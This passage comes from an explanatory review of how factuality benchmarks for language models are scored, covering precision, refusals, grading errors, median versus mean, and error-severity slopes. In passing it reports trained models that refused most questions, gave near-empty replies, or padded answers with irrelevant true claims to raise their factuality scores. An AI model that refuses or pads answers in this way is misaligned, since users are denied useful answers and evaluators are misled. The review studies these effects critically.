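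Empty answers widen the gap between pooled and average precision, because they add no claims to the pool but lower the average if they count as zero. Amatya and colleagues tested several training methods, and the model trained with one of them, FAITH, gave very short replies, often with no claims to check. On a set of general factual requests, about 80% of the few claims it made were supported. Its average precision was 10% when empty answers counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

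Refusals raise the same problem. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies in the study by Min and colleagues, while InstructGPT declined only 0.5%. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, halving ChatGPT's lead.

Leaving out refusals can make a model look better when it gives fewer correct answers. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 short questions to a published model trained with a method called KnowRL. It refused 93% of them and answered two correctly, while the original model answered nine correctly. But its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 5.7%, up from the original model's 2.0%.

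### Lists that score zero

Complete failures are easier to see when the correct answer is a known list. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) collects 9,045 such questions from Wikipedia tables, each with three to ten correct entries. A program splits the model's list into entries and pairs them with the most similar ones on the reference list. An AI judge marks each pair right or wrong, and surplus entries count as wrong. The score is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall measured against the full reference list.

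Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 had the highest mean score, 36.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34.6%, but few of its answers scored near that, since 39.2% scored 0 and the rest averaged about 57%. Most of the 34 models had similar zero-inflated distributions, with many zeros and a spread of partial scores above them. The strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, had two peaks, with a large group of answers at each end of the scale.

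Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe the zeros as failures to produce correctly formatted list entries, but their figures suggest that format is only part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the separate test of list format on 21.7% of questions. Even if all of those answers scored 0, another 17.5% of its answers scored 0 despite having the right format, and these make up 45% of its zeros.

An answer can fail the format test and still score well. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B failed when it added unrequested details to a list of film awards, but it scored 0.89 because it named all four correct awards and only one wrong one.

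Missing knowledge matters more. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave Claude Opus 4.6 the relevant Wikipedia page and kept the formatting rules, its mean score rose to 84.7%.

Misreading a question can also make the whole answer wrong. When asked which players made up a regional all-tournament team in college basketball in 2018, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed four university teams in perfect format and scored 0. With extended reasoning, it named four of the six players and scored 0.73.

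### Training for factuality

Amatya and colleagues tested whether special training reduces false claims. They applied each of five published methods to the same small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results with VeriScore on about 490 biographies and 250 general requests. They also used two sets of short questions.

No method substantially improved on the untrained model. On biographies, the untrained model had a mean precision of 35.1%. FAITH had the highest, 37.4%, but its replies averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, FactGRPO raised F1@K on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain was no longer significant when they increased K from 20 to 23.

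For every method that produced full-length answers, the number of false claims per biography still had a long tail, with a few biographies containing far more than the rest. Length explains some of this, since an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong.

The methods may still work despite these results, because the researchers trained each one only once, on a single small model, and often for less time than its inventors had. A fourth method, FactAlign, did better in its original setting. Its published model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims per answer than the model it started from.

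### How much of the tail comes from the grading

Changes in grading affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and two training methods that had scored below it now scored above it. In an earlier round of scoring, raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. Switching to a different AI judge changed up to a third of the grades on one set of short questions. Even with the same settings, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

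Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The untrained model's average biography had about 12 accepted claims and 16 rejected ones. If the same error rates held there, five or six of the rejected claims, roughly a third, would actually be supported, and the pooled precision would rise from about 43% to 62%. This estimate is rough, because the sample was small and contained equal shares of accepted and rejected claims from several models. It may also be too low, because the researchers judged each claim only by the evidence the search had found, so a true claim without such evidence still counted as unsupported.

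Scattered grading errors lower the average without creating many very low scores. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random, a perfect answer with 20 claims scores 0.95 on average, and only about one such answer in 400 scores 0.75 or less. A good answer falls into the lower tail only when the grader wrongly rejects many of its claims. This can happen when the person is obscure and the search finds little about them, so some of the fall in precision for rare subjects may reflect thin evidence rather than false claims. Min and colleagues found a related problem among 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven conflicted only with the Wikipedia page as a whole, often because the page did not mention them, and three were the annotators' own mistakes.

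ListQA avoids the search problem because it has fixed reference answers. Four AI judges each gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0 on 37.8% to 39.7% of questions, so the choice of judge explains very few of the zeros. Strict marking explains some of the partial scores. When asked about new sports venues in California, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct year, city, capacity and type for one arena but named only one of its two home teams. The whole entry counted as wrong, which lowered the answer's score from 0.75 to 0.50.

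Unclear questions also cause some zeros. One question, about which Academy Awards *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won, didn't specify which film version. The reference list was for the 2022 film, so Qwen 3.5 4B scored 0 for an answer that included best picture and best director, which the 1930 film won. Such cases seem rare. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 questions and found faults in eight, mostly ambiguous wording.

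Despite these problems, splitting an answer into claims seems to work better than asking an AI judge for a single verdict. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) added more and more errors to correct answers, producing five versions of each in a known order of accuracy. In one example, the mildest change moved the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August, and the most extreme version had the American colonies breaking away from Spain. Methods that compare claims one by one tracked the growing number of errors more closely than single AI judges did.

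Claim-by-claim grading can also give a high score to a useless answer. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. Nearly all of these general claims were true, and the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality during training. For every method that produced long answers, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies. Removing these claims lowered average precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. These reductions are upper limits, because the AI model that judged relevance discarded many claims that the human checkers considered relevant.

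## Scores whose median stays high while the low end worsens

In BEATS, the bias test described earlier, the median accuracy rating was 8 to 9 out of 10, but a few answers were rated near 2. Abhishek and colleagues also had the test's three AI judges rate each answer's risk of spreading misinformation. The risk rating was high (7 or more) for 4.89% of answers, while 2.66% of all answers had both a high risk rating and a low accuracy rating (3 or less). Nearly half of the high-risk answers were therefore rated above 3 for accuracy.

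The judges had no reference answers to check against, and many of the questions are ambiguous or disputed. Abhishek and colleagues advise confirming the ratings by other means. A high median can also come from a judge that gives most items the same grade. In *SkillCenter* (2026), a library of instructions for AI agents, an AI scorer gave a quality score of 4 out of 5 to 69% to 86% of the items from each of five kinds of source, from journals to web forums, so all five medians were 4. The library's developers attribute this to the scorer, not the material.

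Scores for answers to a single question can also have a low tail. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024) generated and scored 64 answers to each question for *TSO*, a paper on training models with answers from several sources. The scores for a question tended to be negatively skewed, and they concluded that some "severely low-quality" answers may exist among the good ones. Their scoring criteria include conciseness, logic and comprehension as well as factuality. They also collected answers from models of several sizes and versions, so weaker models may have produced some of the low-scoring answers.

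Chen and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values produce most of the spread. For many questions it was below 3, the value for a normal curve. Kurtosis is always at least 1 plus the square of the skewness, so a question with kurtosis below 3 must have a skewness between −1.41 and 1.41. The earlier example of 100 answers, with ten at 0.2, had a skewness of −2.6. The poor answers to those low-kurtosis questions must have formed a fairly broad low end, because one or two very poor answers among 64 nearly identical good ones would have produced far more skew.

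### Translations with a median score of 100

BEATS and TSO each give a single snapshot, so neither can show a change that the median fails to reflect. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) provides a before-and-after comparison, although its scores rate translations rather than models' answers to questions. XHotpotQA is a test that mixes 24 languages, made by machine-translating an English set of questions, supporting passages and short reference answers. GPT-4o mini translated one version and Gemma 4 31B translated a second. Another model, GLM-5.2, then compared samples of the translations with the English originals and scored them from 0 to 100. Low scores therefore point to possible faults in the test material.

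The table shows results for 460 translated reference answers from each version. The counts and the mean of the worst quarter follow from the published figures.

| Version | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Scores below 80 | Mean of worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 95.47 | 14.47 | 28 (6.1%) | 81.9 |
| Second | 100 | 94.18 | 19.46 | 31 (6.7%) | 76.7 |

The second version had only three more scores below 80, so most of the change comes from how low those scores were, which can be estimated from the standard deviations. At least three quarters of the translations scored 100, and any others at 80 or above lost at most 20 points each, so most of the spread must come from the few below 80. Their typical shortfall from 100 (the root mean square) works out to between 50 and 61 points in the first version and between 71 and 78 in the second.

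Twenty Thai answers account for the entire drop in the mean. Their average was 30.7 points lower in the second version, a combined loss of 614 points, while the net loss across all 460 answers was about 593. Twelve of the 20 were exact copies of the English, and these averaged 48.

Some of those low scores may be judging errors. The judge's instructions capped untranslated copies at 10 points but exempted names that a language conventionally leaves in Latin script, and Barati and colleagues found that the judge applied this exemption unevenly. The two samples also contained different answers, and the difference between their means could be due to chance. The comparison shows that a median can stay high while the low end worsens, but it is weak evidence that the second set of translations was worse.

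The median did change for the translated paragraphs, where fewer scores were at the maximum. It rose from 94 to 96, and the share of scores below 80 fell from 9.9% to 3.5%.

### A training run in which the median kept improving

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, compared the mean and median of cross-entropy loss during training. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). It is 0 when the model is certain of the correct token and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Lower loss is better, so the worst results are the highest values.

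The researchers invented 120 facts about fictional entities and wrote 30 question-and-answer versions of each, differing only in wording. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 20 of the versions and tested it on the other ten, which gave 1,200 test questions. Training lasted 12 epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Measure on the test questions | Epoch 4 | Epoch 12 |
|---|---|---|
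| Median loss | 0.00094 | 0.00010 |
| Mean loss | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| 95th percentile of loss | 1.014 | 1.491 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.8% |

The median was already close to zero at epoch 4 and kept falling, while the 95th percentile rose by 47% and the 99th by 77%. In terms of probability, the model's confidence in the right token went from 99.9% to 99.99% at the median, but at the 95th percentile it dropped from 36% to 23%. A developer who picked the version with the lowest median loss would have chosen epoch 12. The mean, the 95th percentile and accuracy all favoured epoch 4. (Another table in the paper has slightly different accuracies, with epoch 5 the best, but epoch 12 is still worse than epoch 4.)

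The three-point drop in accuracy, which Guo and colleagues treat as small beside the 60% rise in mean loss, amounts to about 35 more wrong answers in 1,200, almost a quarter more than at epoch 4. The rise in mean loss does overstate the decline, because mean loss also rose on questions that the model answered correctly, from 0.20 to 0.32.

The tail grew because of how some questions were worded, not because the model had forgotten the facts. Most of the 20 test questions with the highest loss were fill-in-the-blank questions, such as one asking what floats above the invented place Nimbusglade. The model favoured a question mark over the correct name, although it correctly answered differently worded questions about the same facts.

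Over all 12 epochs, the median loss correlated with the failure rate much more strongly than the mean loss did (0.84 against 0.27). Most of the change in accuracy came in the first four epochs, when accuracy rose from 73% to 88% and the median loss fell. After that, the median loss kept falling while accuracy declined. A summary statistic can therefore correlate well with quality over a whole training run and still lead to choosing the wrong version at the end.

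### Extreme values that distort the mean

In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, the median was the better guide. They trained student models to imitate a teacher model's predictions on a collection of simple stories, a method called distillation. One student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while others learned only from the probabilities for the 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

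The five-token student had the lowest median loss (0.525, compared with 0.632 for the student that learned from all the probabilities) but the highest mean loss (1.708, compared with 1.489). It also had the highest rating (2.06, compared with 1.92). Across 15 saved versions of the teacher and its students, rating had a correlation of −0.94 with median loss but only −0.22 with mean loss. Among 18 versions trained without distillation, both correlations were about −0.98.

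A small share of tokens caused the split. The five-token student had a loss above 10 on 2.9% of tokens, meaning it gave the right token a probability below 1 in 22,000. The teacher did so on 0.4%. The difference adds roughly 0.25 to the student's mean loss, nearly the whole gap between the two models' means (1.708 and 1.442).

The ratings could hardly reflect this tail, because Claude rated text that the students had written, while the tail came from words in the original stories to which the student had given almost no probability. The ratings also measured story quality rather than factual accuracy, which often depends on rare names and dates, so a different model might have scored best on a factual test. Guo and colleagues recommend the mean when the probabilities of rare tokens matter. The teacher was rated 2.01, and the five-token student's lead over it was within sampling error.

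*FLARE* (2026), a method for rating embedding models (programs that turn texts into lists of numbers), also uses the median by default. On two sentence-similarity datasets, median-based ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the models' actual performance, compared with 0.45 or less for the mean, which a few abnormal scores had distorted. But the mean did better on a set of philosophical texts, 0.62 to 0.43, and the average Pearson correlations over all tasks were almost equal, at 0.56 for the median and 0.54 for the mean.

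Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe problems with using the mean or the median to summarize the scores of game-playing programs. Two programs had inflated means because of normalized scores above 50 on a single game, where 1 is roughly human level. A program could also score zero on nearly half of the tasks without lowering its median.

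### Choosing between the mean and the median

Because a factuality score lies between 0 and 1, one answer in 100 can move the mean by at most 0.01. The usual argument for preferring the median, that a few extreme values can distort the mean, is therefore weaker here than for game scores or cross-entropy losses, which can be hundreds of times larger than a typical value. The median is still useful when the low scores may be grading mistakes, as with some of the Thai translations, or when a reader wants to know about the typical answer. It stops being informative once more than half of the scores are at the top of the scale, as in the clinical studies where several chatbots had the same perfect median.

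The mean is the right summary when the total number of errors matters. Health economists face the same choice, because a few very expensive patients pull the mean cost above the median. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a literature review, says that decision makers need the mean for budgeting, while the median helps readers who want the expected cost for an individual patient, and it recommends reporting both. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* also says that the mean is the figure policy makers need, even though the costs are skewed.

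If a chatbot gives a million answers a day, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a mean score of 0.95 means that 50,000 answers a day are wrong. A median of 1 shows only that the number of wrong answers is no more than half a million.

One answer that loses 1.0 lowers the mean by the same amount as ten answers that each lose 0.1. When a single very bad answer can do serious damage, the tail average is more useful than the mean or the median.

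Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this advice. The method suits tests with a few unrepresentative outliers, but on a factuality test it discards the lowest-scoring answers, which users have most reason to worry about. In the example of 100 answers, the interquartile mean is 1.0, the same as the median, and for both versions of the XHotpotQA answers it is 100.

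The performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, gives the share of scores at or above each possible threshold, so it includes the lowest scores. In the example of 100 answers, 90% score at least 0.5 and 80% score at least 0.95. The steady model always scores 0.91, so all of its answers meet the first threshold and none meet the second. A reader can choose the threshold that matches the intended use.

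Guo and colleagues suggest that developers comparing several versions of a model check whether the mean, median and 95th percentile of loss rank the versions in the same order. In their story experiments, the mean and median agreed on 96% of pairs of models trained without distillation, so the choice between them hardly mattered. In the distillation group, they agreed on only 51% of pairs.

The choice between mean and median also affects what developers have reason to fix. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how many test datasets a developer would have to train on to put a model at the top of a leaderboard. Improving on any dataset helps if the leaderboard uses the mean, but if it uses the median, an improvement helps only when it raises a score from below the best competing model's median to at least that level.

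## Errors graded by severity

A right-or-wrong test counts a date that is off by a year and an invented court ruling as one error each. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tries to measure this difference in severity and argues that models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how bad their errors are.

Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The questions cover eight fields, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. A language model wrote them all, and some of the hard ones are meant to provoke invented answers. Wang tested no proprietary or reasoning models, so the results do not cover the leading systems of 2026.

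Each answer gets a severity score from 0 (correct) to 4, in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, and the wrong year for a major event scores 2. An answer based on the wrong law scores 3, and an invented statute presented without any sign of doubt scores 4. Higher scores mean worse errors, so the worst answers lie in the upper tail.

Two AI judges score every answer, and no model judges itself. If their scores are within one point of each other, the final score is their mean. Otherwise, a third judge scores the answer, and the final score is the median of the three. As a check, three human raters scored 519 answers from 15 of the models without knowing which model had written them or how the AI judges had scored them.

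### A slope borrowed from earthquakes

Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and the numbers fall off in a regular way. If N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, then

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

This is the Gutenberg–Richter law. The constant a depends on the total number of earthquakes, and b is the slope. Each extra point of magnitude divides the number of earthquakes by 10ᵇ, so a lower b means a larger share of big earthquakes. For ordinary tectonic earthquakes, b is usually close to 1, so the number drops about tenfold per point (Geffers, Main and Naylor, 2022, *Biases in estimating b-values from small earthquake catalogues*).

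Wang replaces magnitude with severity and estimates the slope for each model as

b = 0.434 / (mean severity − cutoff + 0.25)

The mean covers only errors at or above the cutoff, 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e, and 0.25 is half of one step on the scale. With a cutoff of 1, a mean severity of 1.5 gives a slope of 0.58, and a milder mean of 1.2 gives 0.97. An algorithm chooses each model's cutoff by looking for the point above which the line fits best.

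The formula assumes that errors become exponentially rarer as severity rises. Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues warn in *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value* (2019) that the slope means little when the data do not follow an exponential curve. In Wang's data, another curve fitted better for 17 of the 21 models.

### Two models with the same error rate

Wang's main example is a pair of models that each gave a wrong answer to 58.6% of the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B a slope of 1.122. If those lines held from severity 1 to severity 3, the share of errors of at least severity 1 that reached severity 3 would be

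DeepSeek-V3.2: 10^(−2 × 0.655) = 4.9%

Ministral-14B: 10^(−2 × 1.122) = 0.6%

DeepSeek would then make more than eight times as many severe errors as a model with the same accuracy. This only illustrates what the slopes would imply, because the actual counts do not show the gap. The example comes from an earlier set of 4,000 questions, for which Wang published rates per million at several levels of severity. The figures below are those rates converted back into numbers of answers, out of about 3,990 for each model.

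| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 599 | 831 |
| 2.0 | 277 | 399 |
| 2.5 | 44 | 73 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

Each model had 17 answers at severity 3 or above. Ministral, which should have the lighter tail, had more answers than DeepSeek at all the other levels in the table.

The slopes differ because they were calculated with different cutoffs. Ministral's slope of 1.122 covers only the 73 answers at 2.5 or above, while DeepSeek's covers all or nearly all of its errors. With a shared cutoff of 1.5, the formula gives 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for Ministral. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both, the ranking reverses because Ministral's slope drops to 0.53, below DeepSeek's.

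Wang's results for the full 10,000 questions provide a better example. Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had nearly the same accuracy, with 55.8% and 56.4% of answers wrong, but 371 of Gemma's answers reached severity 3, about nine times as many as Mistral's 41. The slopes, which have the same cutoff for both models, do not clearly differ, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.97 to 1.11 for Gemma and 1.06 to 1.45 for Mistral). A slope describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above the cutoff and does not depend on how many errors reach it.

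Part of the ninefold gap may come from the scoring. Wang reports that the second judge often failed on answers from small models, leaving only one score. Averaging two scores pulls extremes toward the middle (a 3 and a 2 become 2.5), so models with only one judge will tend to have more answers at 3 or above.

### How the slope depends on the cutoff

The scale ends at 4. Marzocchi and colleagues found that the formula can substantially overestimate the slope when the top of the scale is two points or less above the cutoff, as it is for 19 of the 21 models on the full set of questions.

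If a model's true slope is 0.5, the formula returns 0.51 with a cutoff of 0.5 but 0.76 with a cutoff of 3, where only three scores are possible (3, 3.5 and 4). The wide half-point steps cause an error in the other direction, which roughly cancels the first near a true slope of 1 but not at lower slopes. Small samples add to the problem. In simulations, Geffers and colleagues found that a cutoff set too high, which leaves too few events, regularly produces slopes that are too steep.

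The result on model size also depends on the cutoff. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger models had lower slopes, with a correlation of −0.56. Wang concludes that larger models have heavier severity tails. But when every model has the same cutoff, the correlation is positive, at +0.84 for a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 for a cutoff of 0.5.

Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer moderate errors relative to small slips, but a bigger share of their worst errors are extreme. The published slopes do not support this well. Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-2-27B, two of the largest dense models, had the lowest slopes in that comparison, 0.57 and 0.62. Both slopes are the same as those for a cutoff of 0.5, so they describe all of the two models' errors rather than the upper tail.

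Before running the study, Wang registered three checks of whether the slopes were stable. Two failed:

- Merging the nine severity levels into seven or five should have left the ranking of models nearly unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.85. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.16.
- Correcting for judges who exaggerate severity gave a correlation of 0.847, just under the same limit.
- Refitting the slopes on random halves of the data passed, also narrowly.

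The first failure is the serious one, because the ranking depends on fine distinctions that people may not be able to make. In a pilot study, human raters reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels.

Wang also compared the slope with a simpler measure, the number of errors at severity 3 or above divided by the number at severity 1 or above. A model with a low slope should have a high ratio, so the two should have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was +0.13, close to zero.

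Another registered test used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance (a correlation of 0.44, against a target of 0.75), but only 4 of the 21 came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and most were too low. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and a line fitted to easy questions does not account for that increase.

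### Who decided how severe the errors were

The AI judges agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a single judge scored 0.37 and the average of two scored 0.55. The human raters agreed more closely, with 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

The judges also tended to overstate severity. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Common causes were caveats around correct answers and correct numbers rounded differently from the reference. In a pilot of 100 answers, the judges caught everything that a human rated 2.5 or higher, but fewer than one in five of the answers they flagged at that level deserved it. The true number of severe errors may therefore be much smaller than the counts above. Comparisons between models are safer, but they could still be skewed because the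 share of exaggerated scores varied from 15% to 55% by model.

About 120 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other. Using the AI scores, Wang found 31 such pairs with slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Comparing the number of answers at severity 3 or above separated 58 pairs. This supports Wang's general claim that models with similar accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are, and suggests that simple counts reveal the difference better than slopes do.

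The paper's headline figure is higher, at 85 of 210 pairs, and Wang attributes it to human scores. It cannot have come from the 519-answer study, which covered only 15 models, or 105 pairs, with about 35 answers from each model.

Thirty-five answers give only a rough estimate of a model's slope. The standard error of a slope b is about b/√n, where n is the number of errors used. The slopes based on human scores ran from 0.72 to 1.27. With 35 errors per model, the 95% interval for the lowest slope would reach up to about 0.96 and the interval for the highest down to about 0.85, so even these two intervals would overlap. Wang also drew the sample from five bands of severity, so its mix of mild and severe errors partly reflects that choice.

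Wang elsewhere mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix cited for them has only AI-judge results. Three people spending a minute on each answer would have needed more than 9,000 hours in total. The scores may be AI scores adjusted to resemble human ones, though Wang describes no such step. Wang also presents the example of DeepSeek and Ministral as based on human scores, but its figures are the same as those in the tables of AI scores. 31 is the safer number until the origin of the 85 pairs is clear.

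The human raters also sorted the errors by cause. Of the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications, while 39% of the most severe were fabrications. Wang takes this to mean that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. But only invented information can receive the scale's two highest scores, so some of the pattern follows from the definitions.

### Severity scales in medicine and translation

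Medical researchers can grade an error's severity by the harm it could cause a patient. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of whether models repeat clinicians' mistakes, uses World Health Organization categories that run from no harm to death. Symptomatic harm is "severe" if it requires life-saving or other major treatment, shortens life, or causes major lasting damage.

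*First, do NOHARM*, the test of medical advice described earlier, builds on the same definitions. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions in advance for the harm of taking it and the harm of leaving it out. An AI grader then only had to match a model's advice to the rated actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect). ERRORQUAKE's judges had a harder task because they had to decide the severity of each new answer themselves.

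The rule for settling disagreements between raters can change the results considerably. NOHARM counted an error as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. The study of clinicians' mistakes had two clinicians label some items and kept the more severe label. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of calling an error severe, the first rule would classify it as severe 51% of the time and the second would do so 96% of the time.

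The safest system in NOHARM gave advice with potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Giving no advice would have had that potential in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. A system that sometimes omits an important test can therefore be safer than no system if the patient has no other source of advice.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, show how much AI judges can differ when they rate harm directly. Five models scored 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the jury's average, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for factual harm were 0.4 times the average.

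Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median of the five judges' scores for each kind of harm and call an answer critical if any median is at least 0.4. This prevents one erratic judge from deciding the outcome, but it also overrules a judge that is the only one to detect a real danger. One of the five judges, Ministral-14B, also generated all the answers.

To combine errors of different severity into one score, researchers have to decide how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, gives a minor error a weight of 1, a major error 5 and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. It dropped a separate "critical" category because raters were expected to disagree about where it began. *LQM* (2026), another translation scale, keeps the category and gives it a weight of 25.

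NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harm 1, 8 and 24. It uses these weights because nearby values produced similar rankings of the systems. This stability does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

### Average harm and average score

There is a strong case for ignoring the shape of the distribution and looking only at the mean. Suppose harm has a unit, such as days of illness or dollars lost. Then

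expected total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

A hospital network that wants the least total harm should choose the system with the lowest average harm, however skewed the harms are and even if failures in different uses are connected. It does not need to know the median, the skewness or the tail average. The same applies to a single patient who cannot tell which answers will be bad, because that patient's expected harm is also the average.

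Choosing a system by its worst cases can lead to more harm overall. Suppose one system causes 100 units of harm in 1 of every 10,000 answers, while another causes 1 unit in 1 of every 20. Over a million answers, the first causes 10,000 units and the second 50,000. The first system's worst answers are 100 times as bad, but choosing the second system for that reason would cause five times as much harm. If the units already reflect how bad each outcome is, giving extra weight to disasters counts their severity twice.

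This argument concerns average harm, but factuality tests report average scores. An average score reflects average harm only if harm rises in proportion to the points lost. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A makes 60 mild errors and model B makes 20 severe ones. The table shows each model's error total under different severity weights.

| Weights for mild, moderate and severe | Model A (60 mild) | Model B (20 severe) |
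|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (a count of errors) | 60 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1, 8, 24 (NOHARM) | 60 | 480 |
| 1, 5, 25 (translation) | 60 | 500 |

On a test that deducts one, two or three points per error, models A and B have the same average score. If NOHARM's weights reflect real harm, B causes eight times as much harm as A. A plain error rate makes B look three times better than A. The mean is still the right summary in every case, provided it is calculated from the harm the errors cause.

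Better scoring can solve this problem only if someone knows how to weight the errors. Model B is worse than model A whenever a severe error is more than three times as bad as a mild one, so a rough estimate of that ratio is enough in this example. If model B made 2 severe errors instead of 20, it would be worse only if the ratio were above 30, and both sets of weights in the table would favour B.

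Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. In the earlier counts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, Ministral had at least as many answers at every severity from 1.5 up. Its errors in that range do about 40% more total harm than DeepSeek's, whether harm is proportional to severity or grows tenfold with each point. Publishing the number of errors at each level lets readers check this with their own weights, which they cannot do with a single slope or average.

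The formula for total harm also gives only an expected value, and the actual total can be very different if failures are connected. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one unit of harm in each of a million uses, so the expected total is 1,000 units. If the failures are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100 units. If they all come from one flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting every answer, the total will be either zero or a million. An organisation that could recover from 1,100 units of harm but not from a million has good reason to prefer a system whose failures are independent.

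## The same question asked in different words

Most of the tests described so far use one wording for each question. People phrase the same question in many ways, and a model that answers one version correctly may fail on another. A right answer on a test is therefore weak evidence that the next person to ask will get a right answer too.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how often this happens. They took questions from six tests and gave each one to 18 to 21 models in at least five wordings, typically seven to ten. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, for example by reordering clauses or making the tone more formal. The researchers discarded near-copies and any version that AI judges did not accept as equivalent to the original. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with this filtering 97% to 98% of the time.

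The share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly estimates its probability of getting that question right. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness from their answers.

### One success or five

Suppose k people ask the same question, each in different words, and the model's success probability on it is p. The chance that all of them get a correct answer is pᵏ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over all the questions on a test gives two measures:

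Reliable@k = average of pᵏ

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 1, Reliable@k and Access@k both equal the mean success probability. As k grows, Reliable@k falls toward the share of questions the model always gets right, and Access@k rises toward the share it gets right at least sometimes.

An all-or-nothing model that always succeeds on half of the questions and always fails on the rest has a mean of 0.5, and so does a coin-flip model that has an even chance of succeeding on every question.

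| Model | Mean | Access@2 | Reliable@2 | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin-flip | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The coin-flip model is better for a programmer who can run every answer through automatic tests and retry after a failure. If nobody checks the answers, or if they go straight into another program, the all-or-nothing model is safer. Factual questions rarely come with an automatic test, and someone who could pick out the right answer from five would seldom need to ask. Access@k therefore tends to overstate what people get from a model when they want facts.

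Each model fails half the time, so the two are equally good for someone who asks once and cannot tell which questions a model is likely to get wrong. The all-or-nothing model becomes more useful if that person can learn which questions it fails on.

Faghih and colleagues estimate Reliable@k from a limited number of wordings as the share of possible sets of k wordings in which every answer is right. If a model gets six of seven wordings right, six of the 21 possible sets of five leave out the wording it got wrong, so Reliable@5 is 6/21, or 0.29. Reliable@k is the counterpart, for answers marked right or wrong, of the worst-at-k score for clinical answers.

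### When reliability curves cross

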